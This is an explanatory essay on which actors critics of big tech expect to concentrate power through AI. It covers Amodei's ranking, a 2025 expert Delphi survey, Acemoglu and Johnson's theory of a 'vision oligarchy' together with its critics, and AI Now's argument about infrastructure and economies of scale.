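# Why critics of big tech see technology firms and their owners as the main concentrators of AI power

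## What is being ranked, and how to read a ranking that is not written down

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to concentrate power, meaning that control over economic and political decisions would pass to fewer people and stay with them, whether or not anyone broke a law. They agree much less about whether those people would be the owners of technology companies, officials who take over their own government, or the rulers of another country.

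Critics of big tech mostly expect AI power to concentrate in the companies and their owners. "Big tech" here means the large technology firms that were dominant before the current AI boom: Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some accounts, Apple and Nvidia. The companies also include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. The two groups overlap because Alphabet owns DeepMind. Owners are listed separately because a founder with a controlling stake can direct a company more or less alone, and can also spend the resulting fortune on politics.

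Other writers worry more about the state. They fear a coup, in which a small group illegally seizes state power. The group might be a head of government and a few loyal officials, or insiders with access to AI systems that nobody else has. These writers put coups first mainly because AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who can now refuse an order. Still others fear foreign governments, in American writing nearly always China's, because they think a country with a long lead in AI could dominate the rest.

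These groups overlap. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay from Governing Transformative AI, lists coups, democratic backsliding and corporate capture (a public body coming to serve the industry it should be governing) among the routes to political power. It also covers a developer that, without seizing anything, collects almost all of the economic benefit from AI it has made widely available. In practice, an official planning a coup might need a lab's help, and a company's hold on a market might depend on officials it has won over, so ranking the actors often means judging who would be the senior partner.

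The order matters because the remedies conflict. A government has a reason to split up its largest firms if it mostly fears them, but to keep them large if it mostly fears a foreign rival.

### Who holds which layer of the industry

AI products come out of a chain of industries, and a firm can be powerful at one link and dependent at the next. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, divide the chain into five layers in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*. The bottom layer is hardware, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do very many calculations at once. Production is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. The second layer is cloud infrastructure, the data centres that house these chips and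 rent out their use. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate this layer, and switching between them may be difficult and costly, according to Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025). Chips and data centres together are called compute. The third layer is training data. The fourth is the models, which developers train on that data using a great deal of compute. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots and coding tools, and is the only one most people see.

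Some firms have made it hard for customers to switch to a competitor. Nvidia's GPUs come bundled with CUDA, a programming platform that has become the industry standard and works only with Nvidia's chips, according to BIS research quoted in Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025). Nvidia's competitors in AI chips include AMD and Intel, as well as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the three big cloud providers, which are moving into the layer beneath their own. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) finds a wider pattern in which the largest AI firms, particularly the American and Chinese ones, grow by adding layers, so that size and breadth go together.

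Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 firms in 32 economies that produce AI goods or services. A person could call the industry crowded based on that count, or close to a monopoly based on GPUs, without getting a fact wrong. Much of the argument about who gains power from AI is about which layer of the industry the others can't do without.

### Three tests for an unwritten order

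A few people publish ranked lists of actors. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei names the actors most likely to misuse AI to take or hold power, "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and admits that the last entry is awkward to write. He places companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

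Amodei's ranking is easier to interpret because he also gives his criteria: access to AI, political power at the outset, and a history of repression. The last two favour states from the start. A critic who counted control over prices, jobs and the direction of research could reach nearly the opposite order from the same facts.

Critics of big tech seldom publish a ranked list of threats like this one. Readers have to infer the order, and they can look for it in three places.

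The best evidence of how a writer ranks dangers, when there is any, is an explicit statement that one of them is the main danger. Still, a sentence about what AI "is really about" can be a slogan, and it can leave open which danger comes second.

Readers can also infer a critic's ranking from whom the proposed remedies would bind. Antitrust suits bind firms, export controls bind chip sellers at home and buyers abroad, and limits on what the police or the army may do with AI bind officials. Because attention is limited, a campaign that spends all of its effort on merger law is presumably not very worried about generals. But people also propose what they think they can win, and one rule can address several dangers.

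The last test is which dangers the writer dismisses or leaves out. Dismissing a danger is much stronger evidence than omitting it, because it shows that the writer considered the danger and judged it small, or concluded that talk of it served somebody's interests.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, indicates a ranking through its stated priority, its remedies and the dangers it dismisses. *Artificial Power*, its 2025 report, describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". *A Roadmap for Action* calls on researchers and advocates to "better target the AI industry" and to make AI matter to movements against tech oligarchy, meaning decisive political influence by a few very wealthy people. The same passage presents politicians as allies whom the industry supports, financially or otherwise. According to the Digital Government Hub's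 summary, *Artificial Power* also argues that stories about national competition and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) obscure the concentration of the market. The implied ranking therefore puts firms and their owners first, with friendly politicians as accessories, and seems to treat the foreign rival more as a distraction from corporate power than as a main concentrator of power, but it doesn't show where AI Now's researchers would place a coup.

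Amodei's essay allows a rough check on an order inferred this way, because it states the true order. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists his remedies as controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and rules on AI transparency. The export controls correctly point to China as first. Transparency rules bind AI companies, so the remedies test would put companies second, when Amodei puts them last. But he also wants those rules for other reasons, including the dangers of bioweapons and of AI systems acting on their own. Democratic governments, second on his written list, don't appear as a target in Semafor's short summary. This is only one case, and a fuller list of remedies might give a better result, but it suggests that the tests are decent at finding who comes first and poor at ranking the rest.

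Ranking "first" can also mean different things. One critic may put technology firms at the top because their power is already growing, while granting that a successful coup would be worse. Another may put them there because competition law offers a way to act against them. Even the list in Amodei's essay mixes criteria a little. It is presented as a ranking by severity, but access to AI and a record of repression bear at least as much on how likely an actor is to try, and to succeed, as on how bad the outcome would be.

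A writer's silence about a threat is the weakest evidence of how they rank it, because it often reflects only their subject. A competition lawyer who writes about mergers, or a labour economist who writes about wages, has not thereby judged that a coup is unlikely. Likewise, a scholar of military takeovers who never mentions cloud contracts has not judged that Amazon is harmless. Silence is stronger evidence when a writer sets out to survey every threat that AI poses to democracy. If that survey leaves out China, the omission probably reflects a judgement.

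### A survey that ranks risks

Asking many experts directly would avoid the need to infer a ranking. The nearest thing to that is a Delphi study, a survey in which panellists answer the same questions over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between, and may revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds.

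The panel considered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. Panellists did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

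"Power centralization" ranked fourth of the 24 risks by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three above it (dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the exact order means very little. The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from power centralization was 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), which placed it third in the list in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risk, the estimate fell only to 11%. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to collect its benefits. When all the experts, whatever their field, chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second to weapons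 and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These are opinions from people who work on AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization, so the severity figures are based on a fairly small group. Still, concentrated power does not seem to be a fringe concern.

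The study does not rank actors. Saeri and colleagues define the risk as power and resources gathering in "certain entities or groups", especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems. That description fits Microsoft, a military junta and the Chinese Communist Party equally well, so a panellist worried about monopoly could have entered the same numbers as one worried about a coup.

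The study asks who is responsible for addressing each of the 24 risks, which is mostly a different question from who causes them. For nearly all of the risks, the experts gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines responsibility as having three parts: an obligation to act, the capability to act, and causal influence, which includes how far an actor contributes to the harm. The last part comes close to blame, but panellists gave a single rating for all three, so readers can't tell whether an actor was rated highly for contributing to a harm or for being obliged or able to address it.

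The panel's written comments are a little more revealing. Saeri and colleagues print five under power centralization, which they chose partly to represent views that several experts shared. In one, an expert imagines the three largest AI corporations selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. In another, the expert points out that the ten largest companies, by then mainly AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500. The third is a prediction that incumbents will use their control of compute and distribution to squeeze out new labs, and in the fourth, AI companies grow so rich that they buy up land and mines. The fifth is about the gap between rich and poor countries. None describes a coup or a Chinese bid for dominance. Five comments are far too few to represent the whole panel, but in these, companies mostly end up with the power.

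## Acemoglu and Johnson: power lies in choosing what technology is for

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for research on how institutions make countries rich or poor. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) covers a thousand years of technology, ending with AI. It gives critics of big tech probably their most developed economic theory.

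Acemoglu and Johnson argue that no technology has a fixed path, so people choose what to develop it for, and whoever persuades others of a vision makes that choice. Today, they say, a few leaders of the technology industry do the persuading, and they favour machines that replace or monitor workers. In their view, everyone else shares in the gains only where workers and citizens have enough power of their own to resist, which they call countervailing power. The book's critics tend to accept some of these premises and reject others.

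### Can anyone choose a technology's direction?

Companies often say that they have to automate because their competitors will. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that in countries where workers have more power, companies have made different choices about machinery and still compete globally. In his review, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans finds this persuasive but rejects the book's conclusions about AI. Acemoglu gave the economist Tyler Cowen an example in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026). When Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers brought in robots, they also redesigned jobs so that workers had new tasks, while American carmakers didn't.

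Noah Smith, an economics blogger, objects in Noahpinion's *Book review* that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s, while American wages only stagnated. This weakens the case for Japan as a model. But many other things went wrong in the Japanese economy after 1990, and carmakers with similar robots still organised the work differently.

Smith's more serious doubt is whether inventors face a "menu of technologies" at all. They may not know in advance whether an invention will create more work than it removes. For instance, some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists then boomed. Smith also found no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for the sake of its workers.

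Acemoglu and Johnson come closest to an answer with the example of HIV/AIDS research. *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, a text adapted from the book, describes how there was very little research into treating the disease in the late 1980s, and many people blamed the patients. Activists such as the playwright Larry Kramer changed how the public saw the disease, then organised and demanded research. Politicians and some leading scientists resisted at first, but the research was eventually funded. By the late 1990s, new drugs could slow the disease, and an effective combination was available by the early 2010s.

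So public pressure can redirect research, at least when everyone can tell whether the research has succeeded, as they can with a drug meant to hold back the virus. But hospitals may have to use a piece of software for some years before anyone knows whether it helps nurses or replaces them, so Smith's objection still stands.

It is easier to defend a weaker version of the premise, that people who fund and run research choose which problems to work on even if they can't foresee every result. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI could develop in several directions and that too much research now goes into full automation, partly because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. A lab whose stated goal is a system that can do everything a person can do has chosen one of those directions.

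### The vision oligarchy

Acemoglu and Johnson define power broadly, as the ability of a person or group to achieve their objectives. If two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. This definition includes both force and persuasion. They think business leaders and technologists owed much of their power in recent decades to persuading Americans that whatever was good for innovation was good for everyone.

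Smith objects on Noahpinion that this is nearly a tautology. If whoever gets the loaf had the power by definition, power can't explain why they got it. He also sees little use in a category that includes both slavery and winning an argument in a free country. His objection to the definition is fair, but the theory doesn't depend on that definition. It needs only the narrower claim that some people start with far more say than others because they run companies, control research budgets and can get journalists and ministers to listen. That claim isn't a tautology, because it could be false.

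Acemoglu and Johnson call the people with this larger say a "vision oligarchy". In a 2023 VoxTalks interview, published in French translation by the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR, 2023), Acemoglu defines it as a small group of people with an outsized voice in debates about the direction of technology. He adds that the present group's members have remarkably similar backgrounds and views of the world. He says economic oligarchy is not what worries him here.

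Johnson made the same distinction two years later. In *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (2025), the IMF's magazine F&D asked him whether a big tech oligarchy was a real concern, and he replied, "Perhaps not oligarchy in the traditional sense." He was concerned about who controls the vision of what technology can and should be, and whether "1 or 2 or 10 people" should drive that discussion. He said this was not personal, since everyone has their own perspective. On that view, replacing today's technology leaders with kinder ones would leave most of the problem in place.

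This account of oligarchy leaves out much of the wealth that an ordinary account would start with. A chief scientist with a modest stake in a frontier lab could have a great deal of say in what gets built, while someone who inherited a billion dollars of Nvidia shares could have none. A tax that took nine-tenths of a founder's fortune but left the founder in charge of the lab would barely change the vision oligarchy, though it would transform the distribution of wealth. The definition also doesn't cover who collects rents and dividends, or what money buys in elections. Acemoglu plainly knows that fortunes and influence have grown together, but in this theory money matters mainly because it helps a person set the agenda.

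### Why the vision favours automation and monitoring

In the CEPR interview, Acemoglu says it is a common belief in Silicon Valley that a few very talented people should design technology and everyone else should adopt it without question. He connects this belief to the power of companies and to an idea he traces to Alan Turing, that the aim of computing is a machine with autonomous intelligence. Anyone who holds that idea will naturally measure progress by how much a machine can do without people. Acemoglu and Johnson would rather measure how useful a machine is to people. A calculator, for example, is extremely useful even though it is not intelligent and does not replace its owner.

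Managers have their own reasons to like machines that work alone. Workers ask for higher wages and make other demands, which a manager who thinks only about shareholders may prefer to avoid. American magazines were already writing about factories without workers in the 1950s, when companies began to install numerically controlled machine tools.

In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu gives four reasons why the industry is attached to automation: big tech's existing business models, concentrated markets that hold back new entrants, an ideological commitment to AGI, and a low opinion of human skill. The first two are familiar concerns in competition law. Acemoglu doesn't expect more competition to be enough, because the other two are beliefs held by people in the industry.

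Monitoring comes from a similar mix of profit and belief. Targeted advertising needs huge amounts of personal data, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people who think the public can't understand technology will see little reason to ask its permission. In one of their examples, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week without their consent to see how emotional posts affected them. Employers also use AI to watch workers more closely, which Acemoglu and Johnson expect to push wages down.

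### How output can rise while wages fall

Many economists have assumed that better technology raises wages more or less by itself, an idea Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon". They reason that when workers produce more, companies want more of them and bid up their pay. But companies hire according to marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker would add. Automation can raise average output per worker without raising marginal productivity, as in a factory that runs with almost no workers and has no reason to hire more.

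Acemoglu worked out the details with the economist Pascual Restrepo in what economists call the task model. It treats production as a set of tasks, each of which falls to either people or machines. New technology then has up to three effects on workers:

- Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour (displacement).
- Cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).
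- New tasks in which people have an advantage bring demand for labour back (reinstatement).

An invented economy with 100 workers and ten tasks shows how these can add up. Customers spend the same amount on each task, and the money goes either to the workers who do it or to the owners of the machines that do it. At the start, workers do eight tasks and total output is worth $1,000, so they receive $800, or $8.00 each. Machines then take over two more tasks, and all the workers crowd into the remaining six.

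| | Tasks done by people | Output | Paid to workers | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | $1,000 | $800 | $8.00 |
| Two tasks automated, output unchanged | 6 of 10 | $1,000 | $600 | $6.00 |
| Output also rises by 10% | 6 of 10 | $1,100 | $660 | $6.60 |
| Two new human tasks also replace two machine tasks | 8 of 10 | $1,100 | $880 | $8.80 |

In the third row, where companies only automate, output rises by 10% and wages fall by 17.5%. Machine owners receive $440 instead of $200. Of the extra $240, $100 comes from economic growth and $140 used to go to workers. If companies also create new tasks for people, wages rise by 10%, in line with output.

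Automation can raise wages in this economy without any new tasks, but only if output grows by more than a third. That is why Acemoglu and Johnson worry most about what they call "so-so automation", which replaces people without being much better than they were. Their example is the self-checkout kiosk that works badly and doesn't improve service. In his review, Gans thinks they underrated AI here. He points out that tools such as GitHub Copilot had already raised some programmers' productivity by as much as half. He argues that companies take the trouble to adopt AI only where the gain is large, and he sees no evidence that companies adopt it with a short-sighted view of what their workers contribute.

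More capable AI would strengthen both the productivity effect and displacement. If machines took nine of the ten tasks in the example, output would have to grow eightfold just to keep wages where they started. Workers could therefore lose even if Gans is right about productivity. Acemoglu told Cowen that models have advanced faster than he expected and that he would raise his forecast of AI's effect on productivity a little.

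The real-world evidence is mixed. Acemoglu says in Conversations with Tyler that automation clearly reduces labour's share of income within companies and sectors. He says his research with Restrepo found falling wages among American workers whose tasks, such as welding and painting, were taken over by robots. He also cites work by the economist David Autor and colleagues suggesting that 40 to 50% of the work Americans do now is related to tasks that are new since the war. Cowen is less worried. He cites a study of France up to 2019 that found no harm to labour's share, and says the American share has only slipped from 62% to 60% once pay in company stock is included.

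On Noahpinion, Smith lists several studies in which companies in Canada, Spain and Japan hired more people after adopting robots. Companies that automate may be growing at the expense of competitors that are laying people off, so company-level studies can't settle what happens to workers as a whole. But that objection doesn't apply to one study on his list, which found that automation increased employment across local labour markets. Smith also notes that when Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at investment in information technology generally, not just robots, they found either no effect on jobs and wages or a positive one. Since AI is software, that result seems at least as relevant as the one about robots.

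### The weavers and the electric factory

The book's history has to show two things: that technical progress can leave workers behind, and that it doesn't have to.

According to Alberto Garzón in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Acemoglu and Johnson estimate in a 2024 paper that mechanisation cut the real wages of British handloom weavers by at least 25%, and that the weavers had no new sectors to move into. The paper also describes how David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind about machinery. He had believed that the economy would absorb displaced workers. In 1821, after entering Parliament and seeing what was happening in the cotton industry, he added a chapter to his main work accepting that machinery could badly hurt the working class.

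Smith disputes the wider claim that most people's incomes stagnated because of the type of machine. He quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimates that between 1770 and 1820 real wages rose by about 12% and output per worker by about 16%. The two sides agree that wages hardly moved, since this is a rise of only about 0.2% a year, but Smith thinks they grew slowly mainly because productivity did. He adds that garment workers in China and Bangladesh used descendants of the same machines while their wages rose quickly.

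The weavers' losses are compatible with Crafts's averages. They show that progress can ruin a whole trade, but they are weaker evidence about workers in general. The comparison with Asia supports the idea that a machine's effects depend on its setting, since a loom that displaces a skilled weaver in one place may offer a first factory job to a farm worker in another. But this also makes it harder to sort machines into good and bad ones beforehand, which redirecting technology would require.

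Acemoglu and Johnson's hopeful example is electricity, which they use to show that a technology can transform production and still increase demand for workers. As Gans summarises it, electric power let engineers and managers reorganise factories around specialised equipment, which created new tasks such as welding, punching and operating particular machines. Greater output then created jobs for clerks, salespeople and administrators in other industries. Even so, the first four decades of the twentieth century were not especially good for workers. The gains spread widely only after the Second World War, when unions were strong, so the example depends on countervailing power as well as new tasks.

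Smith asks how anyone knows that the new tasks outweighed the old ones that electricity removed, such as making candles. If the only evidence is that wages rose, the argument is circular, because it infers the new tasks from the wage growth they are supposed to explain. This is a good objection to the book's account. Autor's later data help somewhat because they measure new tasks separately from wages, but they cover the postwar American labour market, not electricity in particular.

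### Where countervailing power could come from

Acemoglu doesn't expect old-fashioned unions to come back. He says in the CEPR interview that most British and American union leaders bargained over wages and neglected training, the organisation of work and the direction of technology. Unions in Germany and the Nordic countries did better, but they relied on industrial workers, whose numbers have fallen. His preferred example in 2023 was the American screenwriters' strike, because the writers were bargaining over how studios could use AI and who would profit from it.

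Smith would leave the choice of technology alone and change who gets the money. He suggests wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital income, industry-wide bargaining, and worker representation in company decisions, none of which requires officials to predict what an invention will do. If that worked, it would matter much less whose vision guided technology. Acemoglu doubts that governments would ever redistribute enough to make up for lost work, and he thinks people need to contribute to society as well as consume. Much of the disagreement over how much power technology leaders have is about how far governments can correct the effects of their choices afterwards, because that determines how dangerous those choices are.

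### A wider elite in the 2026 book

Acemoglu's *What Happened to Liberal Democracy? Remaking a Politics of Shared Prosperity* (2026) moves the argument from technology to politics. He argues that liberal democracy depended on a promise that everyone would share in prosperity. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that Acemoglu thinks this bargain broke down in the move to a postindustrial economy, when educated people took over the centre-left, grew apart from the working class and stayed quiet as inequality rose.

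The group at fault is therefore much larger than in *Power and Progress* and includes professors, politicians and journalists. Acemoglu counts himself among the left liberals whose tradition failed. Technology leaders look like an extreme case of a broader habit of letting the educated decide. The new book also gives a reason to fear private power even when companies break no law. Acemoglu holds that to be free, people need protection from anyone far more powerful than they are, as well as being left alone by the state. He describes today's technology companies as the most powerful in history.

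His answer is "working-class liberalism", where the working class is everyone whose income comes mainly from work rather than capital. Gerard Di Trolio, in Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), takes the idea seriously but wants a fuller account of class and of how workers would organise. The definition seems too broad to organise around. It covers a cleaner, an electrician and a highly paid engineer at a frontier lab, if most of the engineer's income is wages, and they may want quite different things from AI.

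*The Economist* attacked Acemoglu in August 2026 under a headline calling him "oddly unconvincing". Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, says the article targeted his work on institutions and on AI. It quoted an anonymous economist who accused him of building models to promote failed populist policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*. Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, reports that Acemoglu replied in a letter that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, the criticism was the unconvincing part.

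An anonymous remark about Acemoglu's motives is not evidence about AI. The criticism that his proposals are too vague deserves more attention, particularly since Garzón makes it even while defending him in Jacobin. Garzón argues that the magazine that criticized Acemoglu objected above all to a famous economist wanting to strengthen the working class.

The July 2026 essay does propose equal tax rates on labour and capital, public subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data. But it is unclear who would decide whether a given system is "pro-worker", Acemoglu's term for AI that helps people do new or more sophisticated work. He told Cowen that he does not want a regulator to decide this. He thinks change has to start with a different story about what AI is for, and that public policy comes second. This fits a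 theory in which persuasion created the problem, but companies can ignore a story more easily than they can ignore a tax.

### Democracy or experts

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, with Gans's answer to each. One question was who should decide AI's direction. Acemoglu observes that people in the industry say AI will transform every part of life, and also say that experts should be in charge of it. He finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democracy, because if AI is even half as important as they say, democratic institutions should decide its direction.

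He then sets out the case for leaving it to experts: polarised democracies make bad decisions; most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute; competition between labs, and perhaps between the United States and China, will keep development on a good course; and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust within those limits.

Acemoglu replies that societies can overcome polarisation and that big decisions sometimes bring people together. He has elsewhere pointed to votes on gay marriage in American states and to the grassroots movement for abortion rights in Ireland, where many people changed their minds. These examples are encouraging, but voters in each could answer yes or no. The direction of AI depends on thousands of decisions about data, training and products, many of them technical, which voters can't make by referendum. Citizens could still decide the broad aims and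 leave the methods to experts, much as they do with medicine.

The argument from competition looks weak if the vision oligarchy is real. Competition can lower prices and drive out bad products, but it won't change the direction of AI development if every leading lab wants to build AGI and judges itself by the same measures. Johnson's point about "1 or 2 or 10 people" applies however trustworthy the leaders are.

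Gans accepts some of this. He writes that a person always chooses the objective an AI system learns to pursue, so people in the labs pass their own choices on to everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without anything like a public convention. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2022) had made a similar point in *Democratic control of the means of prediction* by asking who defines the reward, who owns the data and who does the optimising.

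Acemoglu suspects that labs are producing "distorted intelligence" and wants to confine AI to safe domains. Gans objects to this as "anti-experimentation". He argues that if governments had followed such a rule from the start, most people would never have used AI, startups would have had no chance, and only a few would have been able to experiment. Large companies can usually afford approval procedures better than small ones, so the rule could well strengthen the people it was meant to restrain.

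Gans and Acemoglu disagree partly because they are looking at different layers of the industry. Gans is thinking mostly of applications, where millions of people and companies try things out and a strict rule would stop many of them from experimenting. Acemoglu is criticizing how the underlying models are developed, which only a few labs can afford to experiment with. A government could in principle give the public a say over how labs train the largest models and leave most applications free of strict rules.

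### Whom this account puts first within the industry

By this measure, the most powerful people are the heads of frontier labs and the founders and chief executives of the big technology companies that build or fund the leading models, because they decide what those models are for. Venture capitalists rank just below them because they choose which visions to fund. Ordinary shareholders have little power, even though together they own much of the industry.

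Compute suppliers also have less of this power than their profits suggest. Nvidia's chips can run a system that replaces teachers or one that warns teachers which pupils are about to struggle, and the company makes money either way. Its hold on the chip market gives it power over prices and who gets chips, but much less over what customers try to build. A chipmaker would be an exception if it used its profits and fame to promote its own vision for the technology.

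Acemoglu is unsure how long the labs will stay on top. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen argued that many American companies already use cheap open-weight models, often Chinese ones, that are only months behind the best. Acemoglu saw about a 30% chance, a number he admitted he was making up, that profits and power will go to chipmakers or application companies instead of the developers of the main models. He still thinks large language models have a centralising tendency, because their developers try to gather all available data into one model that does everything. He would prefer many specialised models trained on high-quality data for particular jobs, which he said China has more of than the United States.

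## AI Now and the antimonopoly writers: power lies in owning the infrastructure

The AI Now Institute has centred its account of AI on big tech's power since 2023, and *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, explains how that power builds up. In Acemoglu and Johnson's theory, power belongs to the people who decide what a technology is for, whereas AI Now's researchers look at who owns what everyone needs to build it. When they consider ChatGPT, they ask whether the unaccountable power of OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, is good for society, rather than whether the product is useful.

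This view puts AI Now close to the antimonopoly school of law and policy, which sees concentrated private economic power as a threat to democracy as well as a cause of high prices. Both make an economic argument about why large companies can produce AI more cheaply, and a political argument about who depends on whom. The political argument can hold even if much of the economic one is wrong.

### From large models to dependent labs

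The argument starts from the discovery, around 2012, that developers could improve AI models substantially just by applying more data and compute to existing algorithms. Large technology companies had plenty of both and quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that the compute used in leading models grew about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold. At that rate of spending growth, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $9 billion within four years.

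An AI developer needs compute, data, skilled people and a way to reach customers, and few companies can supply all four. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages in each, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*. Smaller cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave can rent out chips but lack most of the rest.

New labs therefore made deals with the companies that had these things. OpenAI got Microsoft's cloud at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return it committed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services and give up a share of its future revenue. Anthropic made deals with Google and Amazon, and the French lab Mistral made one with Microsoft. A cloud company that invests in a lab gets part of the investment back as payment for computing, and chipmakers have similar arrangements. Ramzanali (2025) notes that Nvidia had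 invested in CoreWeave and was becoming one of the largest investors in OpenAI, while OpenAI was buying into AMD, Nvidia's competitor.

These critics also argue that the owners of the infrastructure gain whichever lab wins, because every chatbot answer uses computing that somebody has to pay for. AI Now's researchers think this holds even if models become much more efficient. The owners can charge high prices while compute is scarce, and if it becomes cheap, people will use so much more of it that the owners will still profit.

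The second half of that claim holds only if total spending on computing rises and the cloud companies keep new competitors from taking the extra business. If the price of computing halves, usage has to more than double for spending to rise. So far demand has grown quickly enough. A small piece of supporting evidence comes from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model comparable to OpenAI's. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose, presumably because investors thought cheap models would help companies that already had customers.

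AI Now's researchers, who consider the AI boom a bubble, go further and say that big tech wins even if the boom fails. The companies could use their data centres for other work or cancel leases, while electricity companies that had built power plants for them would pass the cost on to households. This seems overstated. The researchers concede in the same chapter that buildings designed for hot clusters of AI chips are hard to convert, and a company that had spent $100 billion on them would lose a great deal. The claim that households would also pay is more convincing, because contracts between electricity companies and large customers last about two years on average, much less than the life of a power plant.

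### Why the largest producer has the lowest costs

A developer pays a fixed cost once to train a model, however many people use it, and a smaller variable, or marginal, cost each time somebody uses it. When the fixed cost is large, the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows, which is an economy of scale. Using one model for many purposes, such as editing text, checking code and planning holidays, brings a related advantage called an economy of scope.

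For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $50 a year to run for each customer. A company with 10 million customers spends $1.5 billion in the first year, or $150 per customer. A company with 100 million spends $6 billion, or $60 per customer. The larger company could charge $70 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $80 on every customer at that price.

An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. By that definition, the invented industry above is always a natural monopoly, because a second company has to pay for training again. But how much that matters depends on the size of the market:

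| Cost of training | Customers in the market | Cost per customer with one company | Cost per customer with two equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 million | $150 | $250 |
| $1 billion | 100 million | $60 | $70 |
| $10 billion | 100 million | $150 | $250 |
| $10 billion | 1 billion | $60 | $70 |

Having two companies adds $100 per customer in the first and third rows and only $10 in the others. The industry can support fewer companies if training costs grow faster than the market, and more if the market grows faster. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will happen.

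Vipra and Korinek's account of the market changed in little more than a year. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), they expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 55% of the time in these comparisons. They now described competition as fierce, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

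They still saw two ways for the market to become concentrated. One is tipping, where many companies lose money for years until most give up, and the few survivors raise their prices. This happened with several digital platforms in the 2000s. Tipping could be more likely in AI because a lab with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster. AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, and its share of such work has grown since. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, a small lead could turn into a large one.

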